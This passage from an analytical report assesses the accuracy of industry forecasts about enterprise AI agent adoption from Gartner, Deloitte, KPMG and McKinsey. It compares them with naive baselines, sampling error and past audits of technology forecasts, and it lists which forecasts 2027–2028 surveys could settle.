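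Analysts at SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, predicted that technology spending would grow by 5% in 2025. The growth figure in the survey they relied on fell to about 3.4%. When they reviewed the prediction, they gave themselves a C, but another judge could have defended a B or a D. If they had put an 80% chance on growth between 3% and 7%, the outcome would have fallen inside the range. Over many forecasts, about eight in ten such ranges should contain the outcome.

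At the start of the year, technology buyers expected growth of 5.3%. A forecast that copied their figure would have been off by 1.9 percentage points. The analysts' forecast was off by 1.6, so their judgement improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### The no-change baseline

An even simpler forecast to compare against is that the next figure will equal the last one. KPMG's deployment figures for the first three quarters of 2026 were 55%, 53% and 62%, so this forecast would have missed by 2 points and then by 9. The next table extends the test back to the start of the series in mid-2025, when the figure was 33%, and adds a forecast that each change will equal the previous one.

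| Wave | Have deployed agents | Miss, assuming no change | Miss, assuming the last change repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 9 | – |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | 16 | 25 |
| Q1 2026 | 55% | 29 | 45 |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 2 | 31 |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | 9 | 11 |

Over the last four waves, the no-change forecast missed by 14 points on average and the trend forecast by 28. The trend forecast did badly partly because the large swings around the end of 2025 probably weren't real changes in deployment. In a steadier series, it would be harder to beat than the no-change forecast.

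Sampling error also limits how accurate any forecast can be. With 200 respondents and a share near 50%, a forecaster who knew the true share would still miss the published figure by about 2.8 points on average. If the true share had not changed since the previous wave, the no-change forecast would miss by about 4 points on average, so knowing the true share would reduce the error by little more than a point.

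A forecaster therefore shows skill only by beating the baseline over many questions. Someone with no advantage would beat the baseline on at least 15 of 20 questions only about 2% of the time. This assumes the questions are independent, but 20 questions from the same survey wave are not. If a wave happened to include more technology companies, many of its answers would shift together.

A research firm could model a fair test of its forecasts about agents on *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, which registered its forecasts for 102 survey items and its scoring method before the results came out. The plan was to compare the forecasts' squared errors with those of a benchmark and, for the 97 items with enough history, with those of a projection of the past trend, allowing for sampling error.

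### Gartner's 40% of enterprise applications

Gartner's forecast that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents comes due at the end of December 2026, but no public data can show whether it is correct.

The wording is part of the problem. Gartner originally wrote "by 2026", which could have meant the start of the year. Ten days later, it changed the opening sentence to "by the end of 2026" but left "up to 40%" further down. A true share of 12% would fit "up to 40%" but contradict the opening sentence.

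Deloitte's *Agentic AI strategy* quotes another Gartner forecast, that 33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI by 2028. If "agentic AI" and "task-specific agents" mean the same thing, Gartner expects a higher share in 2026 than in 2028. Gartner may have revised its forecast upwards or used two definitions.

The available surveys measure how many companies use agents, but the forecast is about how many applications include them. Gartner (2025) found that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting agents or had implemented them. Those leaders could all be using the same five applications while thousands of other applications had no agent. In the same survey, 45% of leaders with agents in pilots or production said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance, but an application with a disappointing agent would still count towards the 40%.

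To settle the forecast, a researcher could draw 200 products at random from a software catalogue. Two people would have to judge separately whether each product contained an agent that carries out a task from start to finish or only an assistant that depends on a person's input. Gartner warns that people often mistake assistants for agents. A sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, enough to distinguish 40% from 20% but not from 35%. The researcher would also have to choose between counting every product once and giving more weight to those with more users.

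Gartner made a companion forecast that most enterprise applications would have built-in assistants by the end of 2025. That date has passed, and the forecast has the same problem.

### Deloitte's 25% of companies

Deloitte's forecast for 2025 is easier to check, but the result depends on the version. Deloitte's *Autonomous generative AI agents still under development* predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025, rising to 50% in 2027. Elsewhere, Deloitte predicted that the same share would "deploy" agents, which is a much stricter test.

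The closest outcome data come from Deloitte's own 2025 study of emerging technology, which found that 30% of organisations were exploring agents, 38% were piloting them, 14% had systems ready to deploy and 11% were using them in production. These shares add up to 93%, so each organisation probably chose only one stage. If so, 63% had reached at least the pilot stage.

| Version of the forecast | Nearest outcome | Did it come true? |
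|---|---|---|
| 25% launch pilots or proofs of concept | 63% had reached a pilot or gone further | Probably |
| 25% deploy agents | 11% used agents in production | Probably not |

The study doesn't match the forecast exactly. Some of the pilots may have begun before 2025, and the study's percentages are shares of all the organisations surveyed, whereas the forecast covers only those that use generative AI. Excluding organisations that don't use it would raise both figures, but the 11% would reach 25% only if no more than 44% of the organisations surveyed used generative AI.

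The pilot version may also have been easy to meet. FutureCIO's *Tech leaders see agentic AI as a key enabler of sustainable value* reports an earlier Deloitte survey of 2,773 leaders, in which 26% said their organisations were already exploring agents to a large extent and another 42% to some extent. The 2027 forecast of 50% may be even easier to meet, since the 2025 study suggests companies had already passed that level. Production use would be a better measure for 2027.

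### Plans and outcomes

Companies' plans are also forecasts, and McKinsey's survey shows how wrong they can be. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that this was about double the share who said a year later that it had happened, which implies roughly 16%. In 2026, the share expecting cuts rose to 39%. If expectations are again about double the outcome, about 20% will report cuts a year later.

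The 56% in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey also includes plans. In that survey, 32% of companies already allowed some unreviewed changes to live systems, and 24% were working to do so within a year. Adding the two figures means assuming that all of the 24% will succeed.

| Share of the planners that follow through | Companies allowing unreviewed changes by August 2027 |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| Half | 44% |
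| A quarter | 38% |
| None | 32% |

McKinsey's ratio would give 44%, but there are good reasons not to use it here. Cutting jobs takes months and may involve severance pay and negotiations with unions, whereas an administrator can change an agent's permissions in minutes, and a vendor can change them for everyone with a new default. Companies might therefore carry out a larger share of their plans for agents than of their planned job cuts. The share could also be smaller, because one serious incident can end a plan to remove human review.

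The ratio doesn't measure how many companies followed through, either. If 32 of 100 companies expect cuts and 16 make them, but 6 of those 16 hadn't expected to, then only 10 of the 32, or 31%, did what they planned. The VentureBeat calculation needs this follow-through rate, plus an estimate of how many companies will remove review without having planned to.

A ratio from a similar question would be safer. According to BriefGlance's *AI Scaling Stalled by Production Gap, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 25% of companies had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production, and 54% expected to do so within six months. If the 54% includes the companies already there, and half of the planned increase happens, the total would reach about 40%. Deloitte could replace the assumed half with a measured ratio by asking the same companies again after six months. That ratio would still cover all kinds of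 AI and wouldn't show how much those systems may do without approval.

### Analysts' track records

Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer put the accuracy of the firm's predictions at 78% in 2016, according to CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*, and at 80% in 2019, according to Computerworld's *Gartner crystal ball*. If Gartner had given each prediction an 80% probability and 80% had come true, its average Brier score would be 0.16, well below the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a firm that chooses and marks its own predictions can include easy ones and mark them generously.

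Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* has both weaknesses. It lists four hits and two misses, which the firm selected from a longer list. One hit was the prediction that three out of four companies that build ambitious agent systems on their own would fail. Forrester cited an MIT report that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI were getting no return, and estimated that the result for agents was similar, rather than counting the companies that built their own agent systems. Another hit, that the satellite internet service Starlink would reach 6 million customers, is much easier to check because Starlink announced the number.

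Critics have been selective too, citing well-known failures that show analysts can be badly wrong, but not how often. Campbell (2015), in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, complained of never having seen a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester. Campbell worked for a rival, Nucleus Research, and claimed that 94.2% of its own 120 predictions had come true. The failures Campbell cited include IDC's 2011 prediction that Windows Phone would overtake the iPhone. Tech Monitor reports that Windows Phone had less than 1% of the market by the end of 2016.

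No rigorous independent audit of these three firms' predictions appears to exist. *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?*, a website, scores the technology trends Gartner has named each year since 2014, but the scores depend heavily on one scorer's judgement. There may be little demand for anything stricter. The University of Edinburgh Business School's *Background writing on industry analysts* describes fieldwork at analysts' conferences, where people judged predictions by their usefulness as well as their accuracy. Still, one chief information officer told Tech Monitor that an independent review of the big firms' predictions would be worth subscribing to.

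Researchers have audited other technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a significant difference. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended the work to forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, mostly from governments and international bodies. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) looked up the sales of technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had named as breakthroughs between 2001 and 2005.

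| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | The same | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, 10 or more years ahead | The same | 37% |
| Funk | 33 "breakthrough" technologies | Sales above $10 billion, mostly in 2015 | 12% |

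*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the source for the rates from Fye and colleagues. "Close" in the first three rows means within 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Gartner made its forecast about cancelled projects two and a half years before the deadline, so this rule would allow nine months' leeway either way. The forecast would count as a success if cancellations passed 40% between the end of March 2027 and the end of September 2028.

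These rates don't transfer directly to Gartner's forecasts. Under the 30% rule, a forecast fails if the event happens much too early, whereas a forecast that something will happen "by 2028" is still right if it happens early. Funk's rate also depends on the threshold, since only 4 of the 33 technologies passed $10 billion but 12, or 36%, passed $1 billion. Funk left out another seven technologies because their names were too vague to match to any market.

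Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts based on expert opinion 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND. The low rate could reflect that report more than expert opinion in general, so it may not count against an analyst's unexplained judgement. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, argues that past audits of long-range forecasts have many limitations.

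Kott and Perconti reached a more favourable result. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 and had ten senior technologists from the US Army judge them. Overall accuracy was high, and highest for technologies that collect and process information. But a prediction counted as true once a system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use. By that standard, a forecast of fully autonomous business agents would have counted as true in 2025, when such products were on sale, even if hardly any company used them. Forecasts about autonomy levels concern how many companies will grant a permission, so a good record at predicting inventions is only weak evidence that these forecasts will be accurate.

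### What 2027 and 2028 can test

KPMG published its latest two US surveys in June and September 2026, and McKinsey published its annual survey in August. The dates below depend on the survey firms keeping to their timetables and repeating their questions.

| When | Forecast or plan | Source | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents (Gartner) | A new inventory of products | The forecast itself, if the share is far from 40% |
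| Every quarter | Companies keep banning autonomous decisions in high-risk uses | KPMG's US survey, from a starting point of 49% | Changes of more than about 10 points |
| Mid-2027 | Full autonomy stays rare | A repeat of Gartner's 2025 survey | Changes of more than about 6 points from 15% |
| August 2027 | 39% expect AI to cut their workforce | McKinsey's annual survey | A second ratio of plans to outcomes |
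| August 2027 | 24% plan to allow unreviewed changes to live systems | VentureBeat's survey | Little, because respondents select themselves |
| Early 2028 | 50% of companies using generative AI launch agent pilots in 2027 (Deloitte) | Deloitte's surveys | The forecast itself, if Deloitte asks only users of generative AI |
| Early 2028 | 40% of enterprises demote or decommission agents (Gartner) | A new survey question | The forecast itself, once someone fixes its wording |
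| Early 2028 | Companies cancel over 40% of agentic projects (Gartner) | A new count of projects | The same |
| 2028, with a report by March 2029 | At least 10% of UK financial firms have broadly autonomous agents | The Bank of England and FCA survey | The complete question |
| End of 2028 | Over half of enterprises stop paying for assistive AI (Gartner) | A new survey of software buyers | The forecast itself, if the survey also asks what they bought instead |
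| End of 2028 | Agents make at least 15% of work decisions (Gartner) | None | Only narrower questions, such as the share of IT tickets |

The new survey in the third row would need about 360 respondents, the number of IT managers Gartner surveyed in 2025. It should also report companies that have deployed fully autonomous agents separately from those only considering them.

KPMG could help score the forecast about demotions by adding a question to its first survey of 2027 and repeating it a year later, such as "Since June 2026, has your company lowered the autonomy of any AI agent or shut one down, and was this because of an incident?" The two surveys would cover both readings of "by 2027". Asking at the start of 2027 would also spare executives from having to recall events 18 months later.

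Researchers who count cancelled projects must decide which projects to include before they see the results. Suppose some companies had 100 agent projects under way in June 2025 and started another 200 in 2027. By the end of 2027, they had cancelled 45 of the original projects and 20 of the newer ones. The cancellation rate would be 45% for the projects that existed when Gartner made its forecast, but 22% for all 300, because most of the newer ones would have had little time to fail.
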